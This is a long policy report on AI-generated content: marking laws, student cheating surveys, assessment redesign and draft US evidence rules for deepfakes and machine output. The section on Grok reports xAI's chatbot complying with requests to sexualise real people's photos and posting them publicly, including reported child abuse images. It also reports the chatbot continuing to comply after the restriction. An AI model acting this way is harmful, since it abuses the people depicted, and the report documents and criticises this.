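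The code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can show more simply that they comply with the Act. European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. In September 2026, the list did not include Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, or xAI, which makes Grok. Both companies still have to obey the Act if they offer their products in the EU.

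California requires large providers to give the public a free tool for checking whether their systems made a picture, video or recording. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for such tools at 13 companies that seemed large enough for the law to cover. Seven had no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator.

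The audit took place within days of the deadline, so some companies may have been late rather than unwilling. California's penalty may not hurry them much. The state can charge $5,000 per violation and counts each day separately, so a company that had no tool from 2 August to 5 December would owe about $625,000, assuming one violation a day. The EU can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking its marking rules. Older systems have had to comply with those rules for only a few days, so it's too early to judge whether the threat of fines works.

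China's rules go furthest in covering the path from generator to viewer. A platform must label a post as AI-made if it finds a mark in the file's metadata, as possibly AI-made if only the uploader says so, and as suspected AI-made if the platform finds other traces of AI. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging marks. But they only encourage watermarks, and the one hidden mark they require is metadata, which is lost when someone copies text out of a file. Users can ask for output with no visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it and the provider keeps a log for at least six months.

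These laws reduce the disadvantage of being the only company to add marks. They do much less about open-weight models, since someone who runs one at home can switch off its watermark. A marking law can therefore help a platform tell viewers about most of the AI content that people post in good faith, but a court or school still can't assume that a human made unmarked work.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

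Watermarks and provenance labels are meant to prevent deception, but a fake image can harm someone even when everyone knows it is fake. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in ordinary photographs. Grok often complied and posted the result publicly. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* mentions women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly children among the victims.

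Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images Grok made at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated this figure from a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images. The group also estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Even if the true totals were a tenth of these estimates, the amount of abuse would be very large.

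X first warned users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January, it limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, though people could still use them for free in Grok's own app. On 14 January, it said that Grok on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, even for paying subscribers.

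By then, governments had begun to act. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, which regulates online safety in Britain, demanded an explanation from X and opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of 10% of the company's worldwide revenue. The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok and opened its own investigation later in January. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop making and distributing the images. X changed its rules over the same days, so outside pressure probably helped, but it's hard to say which government's action mattered most.

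The restriction often failed at first. After X's announcement, Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked Grok to sexualise them, often adding that the person hadn't consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second round later that month. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or nearly the same requests, so the failure probably had more to do with xAI's choices than with any limit of the technology.

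In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI images were still available on Grok's platform. Hosting old images continued the harm to the women in them, even if Grok made no new ones.

Official remedies took much longer to arrive than the images did. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October, nine months after opening it. In September, it had warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed this new rule or should have enforced the Digital Services Act, which already required large platforms to deal with such risks.

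Even quick enforcement would have undone little of the harm. A school can re-examine a student who submitted a ghostwritten essay and correct the grade, but a woman can't make her colleagues forget a sexualised picture of her that they have seen. Labelling the picture "AI-made" doesn't help much, because it can humiliate her even if nobody believes it is real. She may also have to find and report every copy. American law gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request, and at the rate the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated, Grok would have made more than 500,000 other sexualised images in that time.

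Refusing such requests also burdens honest users much less than refusing coursework requests would. A teacher and a cheating student may type the same words, but an instruction to undress a real person in a photograph is usually enough to identify misuse. A strict rule would still block some legitimate work, such as a swimwear company editing pictures of models with their consent. The company could use other software, and the inconvenience is small compared with the harm the rule prevents.

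If Grok refused, people could still make these images with open-weight models and specialised apps. But they would have to find such a tool and post the picture themselves. On X, they only had to type a short reply under someone's photograph, and Grok published the result where that person's friends and followers could see it.

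## Records from schools and universities that changed assessment

Knowing how many students cheat with AI would help a university decide how much to spend on supervised exams. The largest survey of such cheating covered more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 public research universities in the United States. Igor Chirikov of UC Berkeley ran it in spring 2024 with researchers from Cornell and the University of Technology Sydney, and Science published the results in May 2026. About two-thirds of the students had used generative AI, and almost 40% used it at least monthly, according to an interview with Chirikov by Maya L. Kapoor of UC Berkeley. At least 9% of those who used AI reported using it to cheat.

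### How many students cheat

Chirikov calls the 9% conservative. The survey asked about cheating indirectly, to make honest answers easier, but students still had to recognise that what they had done was against the rules. Those rules differed between courses, from allowing AI even in exams to banning it. The figure is also more than two years old. Among students who used AI daily, 26% cheated, compared with 7% of those who used it monthly. Frequent use may lead students to cheat, or students inclined to cheat may use AI more, and the survey can't separate the two.

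Survey results can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, Newton (2025) asked one group of undergraduates directly whether they had used AI to cheat in the past 12 months. About 8.9% said yes, and another 9.4% said they had used AI but didn't know whether it was cheating.

In a list experiment, the first group counted how many of six harmless statements were true of them, such as one about wearing glasses for reading. The second group saw the same six statements and one more, which said that they had used AI to cheat. Students reported only their totals, so nobody could tell which of them had counted the statement about cheating. If the first group's average had been 2.50 and the second group's 2.72, about 22% of the second group must have counted that statement. Newton's actual estimate from this method was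 21.9%.

The list method protects students but is much less precise, because chance differences in the harmless answers also affect the averages. Newton's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to about 35%, so the true rate could be barely above the direct figure or nearly four times that figure. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) found a similar gap in Vietnam, with 9.6% from direct questions and 23.7% from a list, which makes it more likely that students under-report.

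Neither method shows what students mean by cheating. Newton also asked the first group what they had done, and only 29 of nearly 180 comments described AI producing the main content of an assignment. A dyslexic student who had AI turn research notes into a first draft, and then edited it, called this cheating, while another who had ChatGPT write an essay plan didn't consider that cheating. Yet 85% of the students surveyed said they knew their university's rules. If a university explained its rules better, more students might therefore report cheating, even if nobody changed their behaviour.

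Surveys of ordinary AI use need the same care. The Hechinger Report describes a survey of 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago, in which 60% said they used AI and 90% believed that the average student did. Both groups could be right, because if 60% of students use AI, the typical student does. Some students may also have hidden their own use, which would help explain the gap.

Newton's students estimated that written coursework made up 52% of their assessment on average, and unsupervised online exams 27%. If those estimates are right and don't overlap, almost four-fifths of their assessment was unsupervised. An employer reading a transcript can't tell which grades came from honest work, so even a fairly low rate of cheating makes all of them less informative. *Trained to stop learning*, from the British higher-education news site Wonkhe, found that nearly half of students worry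 that their grades give a false picture, and traces the problem to before AI.

### What the regulator expects of universities

The Office for Students (OfS), which regulates universities in England, and Advance HE, a membership body for universities, spoke to more than 300 students and staff from over 120 institutions between June and September 2026. The resulting OfS report, *Making AI work for students* (2026), found that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without having the skills being tested. It also found that detectors do not identify AI use consistently and that students are often unsure what use is allowed. Interviewees described classmates who finished assessed work in minutes and got marks similar to those of students who worked unaided, according to EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable*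 (2026).

These were round tables, workshops and interviews, so they can show what kinds of problems exist but not how common each one is. McVitty (2026) reports in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI* that the participants came from at least 127 institutions and included 91 students or student representatives, fewer than one per institution.

The finding on detectors is harsher than recent tests of the best software on wholly AI-written text would justify. But the report also points out that a university usually can't establish conclusively whether a student kept to its AI policy, and better software won't solve that problem. If the policy allows AI for ideas but forbids it for drafting, a detector would have to reconstruct how the student worked. Illingworth (2026), in *What UK university AI policies actually do*, examined 96 institutions and concluded that most policies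 use the language of education but function as compliance tools that "deliver audit trails". A form on which students declare their AI use gives the university a record, but students can lie on it.

Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) reports that new guidance from the Office for Students (OfS) urges universities to consider returning to in-person and closed-book exams. The OfS concludes that secure assessment will often be the most effective approach, but it doesn't require every assessment to be an exam. It also welcomes assessments in which students use AI as graduates would in a job, provided they still measure what the student knows and can do.

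The legal duty behind the guidance is broader and does not mention AI. Condition B4 of the Office for Students' *Regulatory framework* requires each assessment to be "valid and reliable" and academic regulations to make awards credible. A university that breaches the condition could face extra registration conditions, a fine, or suspended access to public funding. As a published rule from a public body, the condition has a better claim to legitimacy than a chatbot's refusal policy, and universities can choose how to comply.

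But universities bear the entire cost. McVitty thinks the regulator is right to insist on standards but points out that most institutions are changing their assessment without a roadmap and with little money. Detailed accounts of how others had done it would help them more than another statement of what to achieve. Josh Fleming, the OfS's director of strategy, wants "far greater use of AI-free assessment" but also warned against heavy-handed intervention. Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026) write in *Making AI work for students*, a blog post with the same title as the report, that such intervention could constrain innovation while the technology is changing so fast.

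### A level coursework and devices in the exam hall

Schools in England have less freedom to change assessment, because exam boards set the assessments for A levels, the main qualifications for university entry, and a regulator, Ofqual, oversees the boards. During 2026, Ofqual moved from addressing the misuse of AI in coursework to questioning coursework itself. In April, Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) advised boards on what "all reasonable steps" against students' misuse of AI might involve. Later that year, Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, promised "far, far more scrutiny" of written coursework in reformed qualifications (Dyson, 2026, *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*).

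On 18 November, Bauckham told the boards that it was getting harder to establish whether unsupervised work, particularly extended writing, was entirely a student's own. Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026) says the regulator will soon propose changes to non-exam assessment in A level history and the three A level English qualifications. Other subjects may follow. The letter doesn't say what will replace the current coursework, and Ofqual accepts that some forms of non-exam assessment are less vulnerable than others.

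The second half of the letter concerns wearable technology, which Bauckham says is becoming more sophisticated and "AI-enabled". The boards had until 30 November to explain how they were responding to it, and they must train the relevant school staff by the summer 2027 exams. Schools will therefore need to keep updating how they supervise exams, because glasses with a hidden camera and display could let a student use a language model in the exam room.

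Even so, supervised exams should remain useful for longer than detectors. Developers have to update detectors every time the way AI writes changes, while invigilators only have to keep devices out of the room. That will get harder if the devices come to look like ordinary glasses or hearing aids. Students who need them would then face the most checks, and schools would have to find a way to inspect the glasses and hearing aids without treating those students as suspects.

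### Four ways to redesign assessment

The University of Sydney and the University of Bath divide assessments into two tracks. Fleming and Harrison-Graves describe Bath's "two lane model", in which an assessment must either take place in a closed, AI-free environment or assume that students will use AI. The model eliminates take-home essays with AI bans that the university can't enforce. When AI use is assumed, students have no reason to hide it and the university doesn't need to run a detector.

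Fleming and Harrison-Graves say that the model has made Bath's assessments more resilient, though they give no measurements. Its effect depends largely on how the university combines marks from the two tracks. If each counts for half the grade and AI lifts everyone to 70% on the open work, a student who scores 30% in the supervised exam finishes with 50%. That would be a pass at most British universities, even though the student failed the only test of unaided skill. A university can prevent this by requiring students to pass the supervised exam separately.

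The open track also favours students with better tools. Chirikov's survey found that low-income students, female students and those from underrepresented racial groups used AI less, and Chirikov expects the gap between rich and poor to widen as companies release more expensive models. A university could give all its students the same model, but it couldn't stop some from paying for a better one.

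An oral defence of an essay written at home keeps research and slow drafting as part of the assignment. In supervised writing, students may read and plan at home but write the essay in an exam room. This takes much less staff time than an oral defence, but a student who knows the question in advance can memorise an essay written by AI.

The mathematician Richard Borcherds's alternative is to give students marks for completing the homework, whether or not their answers are right. A copied answer then earns no more than an honest mistake. The maths pupils in Turkey who seem to have copied from a chatbot had a reason to, because their practice scores counted towards their grades. With marks for completion, students can still use AI to finish sooner, but this doesn't give them an unfair grade as long as exams measure the skill.

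The staff times in this table rest on invented but plausible assumptions, and leave out the time needed to mark written work.

| Redesign | Assumption | Extra staff time per student | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised writing | Three hours, one invigilator for every 30 students | 6 minutes | Students memorise a prepared essay or hide a device |
| Oral defence for everyone | 20 minutes, two examiners | 40 minutes | Nerves or lack of fluency hide what a student knows |
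| Oral defence for a random fifth | As above | 8 minutes on average | Most essays go unchecked |
| Credit for completion | No checking beyond whether the work is there | None | Students skip the learning and find out in the exam |

On a course with 300 students, supervised writing would take 30 hours of staff time, and an oral defence for every student would take 200. Holding defences for a randomly chosen fifth of the students would take 40 hours. A student who handed in ten ghostwritten essays over a degree would still have an 89% chance of having to defend at least one. Because selection is random, being called to a defence isn't an accusation. Random selection makes unchecked grades more trustworthy only by deterring cheating.

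Some schools may prefer written tasks that AI does badly. According to FE Week, the study by The Open University and NCFE found that the most robust tasks included writing for a particular audience and reflecting on work practice. Choosing tasks this way is probably the least durable redesign, because the next year's models may do them easily.

### What supervised assessment misses

Kelly Coate, the provost of Richmond American University London, called a return to in-person assessment the "worst thing" universities could do. Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) reports her objection that going analogue is a poor test of students' skills. Chirikov gives a fuller version of the argument. Exams and timed oral tests cover only the narrow set of skills that fit in a short supervised session. Research universities also teach students to struggle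 with material for a long time, going back and forth over a piece of writing or code. If only the exam counts, courses may end up teaching only for the exam.

Supervised exams don't have to be handwritten. Students can spend several hours in an exam hall analysing a dataset on locked-down computers. The e-Assessment Association, which promotes digital testing and so has an interest in the outcome, argues in *AI has exposed weaknesses in university assessment* that universities should ask whether an assessment gives trustworthy evidence of learning, not whether it is online or in person. It says getting that evidence will normally take a combination of methods.

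Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report* describes a stricter proposal to end unsupervised exams, return to in-person assessment and make degree classifications more detailed, so that they show what a graduate has learned. More detailed classifications could also help with Coate's objection. If a transcript listed supervised and unsupervised results separately, a university could keep long projects without asking employers to trust them as much as exams.

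Chris Rust (2026) argues in *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater* that there is no need to choose between coursework and secure assessment, and that the regulator's call for integrity does not mean scrapping coursework and returning to traditional exams. Formative work, which teachers set to help students learn rather than to certify them, doesn't need to be secure, because a student who has AI do it gains no credential from it.

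Students with little time may stop doing coursework that doesn't count toward their grade. Chirikov describes students who compete for high grades, pay a great deal for their education and feel pressure to finish quickly. Some students who spoke to the OfS and Advance HE said they felt pushed to use AI even when they doubted it would help them learn. Instructors can give coursework a small reward by offering credit for completing it or by setting exam questions that are hard to answer without having done it.

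Oral exams raise a different problem because they can reward the way a student speaks. Critics say that students who stammer may need much longer to give the same answer, and that some examiners mistake fluency for understanding. A confident native speaker might speak smoothly without answering the question, while a better-prepared student searches for the English words. Like a biased detector, an oral exam could repeatedly harm the same students, but the harm would be harder to notice because a low mark looks like an ordinary result.

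Universities can reduce this harm and still ask live questions. They can allow extra time, score the content of answers against written criteria, and record the exam so that a second examiner can review it. They can also let a student type answers in a supervised room, so the examiner can still ask follow-up questions but the student doesn't have to speak. These measures take more staff time, but the regulator expects assessment to be accessible as well as secure. Written exams and essays also disadvantage some students, so it is fairer to compare live exams with those formats than with a perfect test.

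### When a university accuses a student

Until universities redesign their assessments, they will go on disciplining students for using AI. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, describes a fair procedure in its *Casework note*. The burden of proving misconduct is on the university. It should explain in writing what it thinks the student did and why, and share all its evidence, including any detector report.

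The standard of proof is the balance of probability, so the university must find that misconduct is more likely than not. A detector score could satisfy this standard and still lead to many unfair decisions. In the earlier example, 90 of the 890 flagged students were honest. Any one flagged student was much more likely than not to have cheated, but a university that acted on flags alone would punish the 90 honest students too.

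The OIA wants universities to weigh a detector's limitations and to consider a range of other evidence:

- A panel can question the student about the work, making allowance for how long ago the student wrote it.
- The student can explain how the work took shape and supply notes or drafts.
- The university can compare the work with the student's earlier assignments, but should say which ones, so that the student can explain any differences.
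- If the university relies on a file's metadata, it should say what it thinks the data show and let the student respond.

Panels should also consider whether their suspicion reflects a bias against how the student writes, for example because the student is disabled or working in a second language.

The OIA says it has received few complaints about AI, almost all of them from students who had been through misconduct procedures. This doesn't show that wrongful accusations are rare. The OIA suggests that students may be less likely to complain after a light penalty, and universities and student representatives have told it that universities are handling more AI cases internally. The OIA also approves of teaching students the rules, instead of punishing them, after a minor or first offence. That limits the damage from a false accusation, although an innocent student may still resent having to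 take the lessons.

An American court considered similar evidence in Harris v. Adams. Hingham High School in Massachusetts had given a pupil failing marks on parts of a history project, and a Saturday detention, for using AI. His parents sued, arguing among other things that the school's handbook had no rule against AI at the time. In November 2024, a federal magistrate judge refused to order the school to undo the punishment while the case went on.

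A detector had prompted the inquiry, but the school didn't rely on it alone. The teacher checked the document's editing history and found that the pupil had spent about 52 minutes in the file, while most of his classmates had spent seven to nine hours. The text also cited books that didn't exist. The judge found that the school could reasonably conclude that the pupil had broken its academic integrity rules, and that he would have understood this because the school had given pupils guidance on AI.

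The ruling was preliminary, and it shows more about how much American courts defer to schools than about how accurate such evidence is. Editing histories can also mislead, because an essay written in one program and pasted into another will seem to have been produced in minutes, and a student can hide the use of a chatbot by retyping its essay slowly. The invented books were better evidence in this case, but current models invent sources less often, so schools can't count on finding them.

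### A conference that lets authors use AI

Universities also have to judge research, and STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has begun to change how it does this. It adopted experimental rules for 2027 because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The program committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) describes the rules. Each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. No author may submit more than five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

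The committee has therefore given up on separating human work from AI work, much as universities do in the open track of a two-track system. A correct proof is useful to other researchers whoever found it. But the conference also affects who gets academic jobs, and for hiring it matters whether authors understand what they submitted. The video is meant to be evidence that they do, but it is weaker evidence than an oral defence because authors can read from an AI-written script and nobody can interrupt with a question.

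The limit of five papers hasn't kept the total down. STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 at previous editions. There might have been even more without the limit, but it restricts only the most prolific authors, not a large number of people who each submit one or two papers. At ten minutes per video, watching all of them once would take reviewers about 280 hours.

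Some theory faculty want to reduce the reward for publishing a lot instead. According to Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026), they have urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. This is easier for a hiring committee with a few finalists to question than for a conference with more than a thousand papers.

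## Records from courts and the makers of evidence rules

An American judge can let a jury see a recording without believing it is genuine. Rule 901 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2011) requires only evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that an item is what the party offering it says it is. The judge asks whether a reasonable jury could find the recording genuine, and the jury then decides whether it is.

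### How a recording reaches the jury

One witness is often enough to authenticate a video. A shopkeeper, for example, can authenticate a video of a robbery by saying that it shows the shop on the night in question. A judge who privately thinks there is only a 40% chance that the video is genuine should still find it authenticated if reasonable jurors could believe the shopkeeper. The other side can then cross-examine the shopkeeper, call an expert and tell the jury that the video is fake.

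For most other questions of admissibility, the judge must personally be persuaded that the necessary facts are more likely true than not. The standard for authentication could be lower because convincing fakes were rare and the jury provided a second check. The jury's check now looks weak, since participants in Wang, Cerrone and Sevier's experiment couldn't tell real recordings from synthetic ones.

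AI creates two problems under these rules. Someone may pass off a fake recording as real, or may openly offer an AI system's conclusion, such as a face-recognition match, that turns out to be wrong. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a panel of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the federal rules, has drafted Rule 901(c) for fakes and Rule 707 for machine conclusions, but neither is in force.

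### Draft Rule 901(c)

The draft adds a stage at which the judge has to decide whether a disputed item is genuine:

1. The party challenging the item presents evidence from which a reasonable person could find that generative AI fabricated all or part of it. Simply calling it a deepfake isn't enough.
2. If the challenger does this, the party offering the item has to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.
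3. If the judge is persuaded, the jury sees the item, and the challenger can still present evidence that it is fake. If not, the jury never sees it.

The challenger normally has to give notice before trial, so that the other side has time to find an expert or a witness.

Suppose a tenant sues a landlord and offers a phone video in which the landlord threatens to change the locks. The landlord says AI made the video.

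| What happens | Present Rule 901 | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant's friend testifies that the person in the video is the landlord | The judge can admit the video | The judge can admit the video |
| The landlord's lawyer says that anyone can make a deepfake | No change | No change, and the judge doesn't inquire further |
| The landlord produces a hotel bill from another city and an expert who found signs of AI editing | The judge still admits the video if a reasonable juror could believe the friend | The tenant has to persuade the judge that the video is probably genuine |
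| The judge sees a 40% chance that the video is genuine | The jury sees it and decides | The jury never sees it |
| The tenant hands over the phone, and an examiner finds the original file on it | The jury has more reason to trust the video | The judge will probably admit the video, and the landlord can still dispute it before the jury |

Under the draft, the friend's testimony would ordinarily not be enough once the landlord had produced real evidence that the video was fake. The committee reasons in its explanatory note that a deepfake can fool someone who knows the person it imitates. The rule would protect the landlord from a fake, but a tenant who had a genuine video and had lost the phone could lose the case.

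The committee's members disagree about how hard the first step would be to pass. According to the minutes attached to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), Jesse Furman, the judge who chairs the committee, thought a defendant might pass it with a sworn statement that they were not the person in the video. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how anyone could pass it if good fakes are undetectable. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, replied that other signs could help, such as where on a device a file came from.

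Furman and Shapiro could both be right, but about different people. A person imitated in a fake knows that the event never happened and can swear to it, while a shop sued over a video of two strangers in its car park may not know whether the event happened. An honest victim's sworn statement can also read exactly like a liar's, so the first step would mostly stop lawyers from speculating and would do less to stop people willing to commit perjury.

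The draft covers only generative AI because the committee accepted law professor Rebecca Delfino's argument that "artificial intelligence" alone might cover security footage that software had merely sharpened. *Deepfakes on Trial 2.0* (Delfino, 2025) offered the committee a rival version of the rule. Delfino had earlier proposed that judges, not juries, decide authenticity, according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*. The committee's draft gives judges only part of that decision, since the judge screens the item but the jury can still reject it.

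### Proposed Rule 707

Suppose police run genuine footage of a robbery through face-recognition software, and the officer who ran the search testifies that the software matched the robber to the defendant. Nobody has faked anything, so Rule 901(c) wouldn't apply. The danger is that the software made a mistake and nobody in court can explain how it works.

An expert who relied on the software would have to satisfy Rule 702, which requires reliable methods. If the officer simply reports the match, it's unclear whether Rule 702 applies. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate a system's output by showing that the system produces accurate results, but the standard for authentication is low. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* explains that the committee wants courts to test AI output for reliability instead.

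Under Rule 707, the prosecution would have to persuade the judge that the match would help the jury, rested on sufficient data, and came from reliable methods reliably applied. The committee's May 2026 revision ordinarily requires an expert. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as studies showing a low error rate. The judge would consider whether the conditions in those studies resembled those in the case, so tests on clear passport photographs might not justify admitting a match made from a blurry camera image.

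Both rules could matter in the tenant's case. Suppose the landlord runs the video through a detector that gives an 86% likelihood that it is fake. According to an article in the committee's papers, such scores often don't account for innocent explanations, such as file compression. The judge could probably still consider the score when deciding whether to admit the video, because most evidence rules don't bind judges on preliminary questions. But if the landlord wanted to show the jury the score without calling an expert, the score would have to satisfy Rule 707.

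### Fake recordings in court

In Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield, a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs submitted videos that supposedly showed a witness speaking. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared them with an authentic video of the witness and found that the plaintiffs' videos had a monotone voice and mouth movements that didn't match the words. One file's metadata listed an iPhone 6 as its source, but the plaintiffs' account required a feature found only on much newer phones. In 2025, Kolakowski ruled that two exhibits were deepfakes and dismissed the whole case as a punishment.

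The case shows that a court can catch a poorly made fake. Capra called it "one of the worst deepfakes ever". Kolakowski also suspected other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to determine whether they were authentic. Courts will tend to catch the worst fakes first, so the known cases are weak evidence of how good or how numerous the missed fakes are.

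In Texas, an informant gave the US government fabricated audiovisual evidence, and a grand jury indicted an innocent person. The government later had the case dismissed without giving a reason on the public docket. The details emerged in open court only in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstructing justice.

*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that nobody has established that AI produced the Texas recordings. The case is still evidence that a fabrication can cause serious harm before any judge rules on it. Rule 901(c) wouldn't have prevented the indictment, because the ordinary rules on admitting evidence don't apply to grand juries. To prevent it, prosecutors would have had to check the recordings before relying on them.

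### Claims that genuine recordings are fake

State v. Amyda raised the opposite problem. The defendant in an Iowa sex-abuse prosecution said that a video of the abuse might be a deepfake, but he pointed to no evidence. In 2026, the Iowa Court of Appeals upheld the decision to admit the video, holding that bare conjecture wasn't enough. This reasoning is close to the first step of draft Rule 901(c).

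The defendant was still able to tell the jury, without support, that the video was fake, which is a simple case of the liar's dividend. Capra thinks judges can already prevent such arguments. In 2019, a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let a defendant demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the case. In 2021, another federal court set aside a judgment after a lawyer told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

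Companies can also try to use the liar's dividend. In Huang v. Tesla, Tesla refused to admit that a video of Elon Musk discussing its Autopilot software was authentic, partly on the grounds that someone so famous is a likely target for deepfakes. As Mitchell recounts, the court criticised Tesla and worried that any famous person could avoid responsibility for recorded statements in the same way.

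Even a weak claim that a recording was altered can take a lot of work to answer. In DeMissie v. Ford, a man suing a Las Vegas casino said that someone had inserted speech into footage from the casino and the police. His evidence was a 2.44-second jolt in the casino's video. The police supplied a sworn statement from a systems administrator, the casino hired a forensic analyst, and the court watched the footage before rejecting the claim. Draft Rule 901(c) might have ended the dispute sooner, though a judge could have treated the jolt as enough evidence to investigate.

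New York's highest court took a very different approach in Matter of M.S., a family case from February 2026. It held, by four votes to three, that nobody had properly authenticated videos that seemed to show an adult having sex with a child. The furniture in the videos matched the room, but the majority gave this little weight because fakes often include real details. It also noted the technical skills of a party who had kept the videos.

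The ruling either excluded genuine evidence of child abuse or protected an adult from a terrible accusation based on fake videos. Judge Singas dissented, arguing that the majority had effectively required an expert whenever anyone "cries 'deepfake'", and praised the federal draft for requiring evidence of fakery first. But a person accused on the basis of a convincing fake might have no evidence except that the accuser knew how to make one.

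Burnley v. Valentin, a federal case in Virginia, shows what the draft's second step could change. The parties disputed whether a recorded phone call contained the defendant's voice or a deepfake of it. After a hearing, the court accepted the recording because someone who knew the defendant's voice had identified it, which is enough under the present rule. Under the draft, if the defendant had first produced evidence of fabrication, the plaintiff would ordinarily have needed more than that identification.

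### What 931 judges reported

In January 2026, the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, asked all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges, and the judges of two specialist courts, to complete a survey. It received 931 replies, a response rate of 45%. The Center asked the judges whether litigants in their cases had "challenged the introduction of a video, photograph, or audio item" as a deepfake. Fifteen judges said yes, 914 said no, and two didn't answer.

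Those 15 judges reported between 24 and 28 challenges in 2024 and 2025. Ten had seen one, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four. The researchers could trace only four of the reported cases. One of these concerned a party's right to show a zoomed-in clip, and another was the prosecution of the Texas informant. Challenges of this kind were therefore rare in federal trial courts, and some of those reported may not have involved AI.

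Few challenges don't necessarily mean few fakes. A party will challenge a fake only if it suspects the recording is fake and thinks the fight is worth the money. Suppose 200 fakes reached these judges and opponents challenged 10 of them, while other parties wrongly challenged 15 genuine recordings. The judges would have seen 25 challenges. They would also have seen 25 if there had been no fakes and parties had wrongly challenged 25 genuine recordings.

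The survey also didn't cover fabricated documents or text messages, such as those that put a Florida woman in jail for two days. It left out state courts, which hear most family disputes and requests for restraining orders. It could also miss fakes in federal criminal cases, because most end in guilty pleas, often before anyone formally challenges the evidence. Erica Yew, a California judge, told NBC News that courts have no central register for reporting fakes. She thinks fake evidence is much more common than public reports suggest.

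In the survey, 82% of the 905 judges who had seen no challenge and answered the question said they would require some initial showing before investigating a claim of fakery. But of the 17 judges who described how they had handled a challenge, only eight had required one. The first step of Rule 901(c) could therefore make practice more consistent, even though most judges already agree with it.

Judges without experience of a challenge favoured amending the rules by 487 to 402. Of the 15 with such experience, five did. This might mean the existing rules work better in practice than judges expect, but with so few judges in the second group, the difference could easily be chance.

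### Why the committee has not acted

Changing a federal evidence rule takes years. After the advisory committee drafts a rule, a second committee has to approve it for public comment. The final version then needs approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress can block it. Capra estimated in April 2026 that Rule 901(c) couldn't take effect before December 2028 even if the committee published it that summer.

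The committee began studying AI in 2023. In 2025 it sent Rule 707 out for public comment but held back Rule 901(c). According to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*, the committee saw less need for comments on deepfakes and wanted a text ready for quick use if problems arose.

Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) reported that lawyers at a hearing in January 2026 were sceptical of Rule 707. Of the 59 written comments received by the February deadline, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

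Some critics thought the rule would have the opposite of its intended effect. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Others feared that the rule would let parties use AI in place of an expert. The revised draft partly addresses this concern by normally requiring an expert.

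Grimm and Grossman (2026), two legal scholars who have long written about AI evidence, supported Rule 707 and asked the committee to publish Rule 901(c) as well. But they agreed with critics that "machine-generated" was unclear, and suggested borrowing from a Maryland rule that defines computer-generated evidence and lists exclusions, according to eDiscovery Today's *Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence* (2026). The committee has since replaced the phrase with "artificial intelligence". Its new definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so lawyers can still dispute whether it includes much ordinary software.

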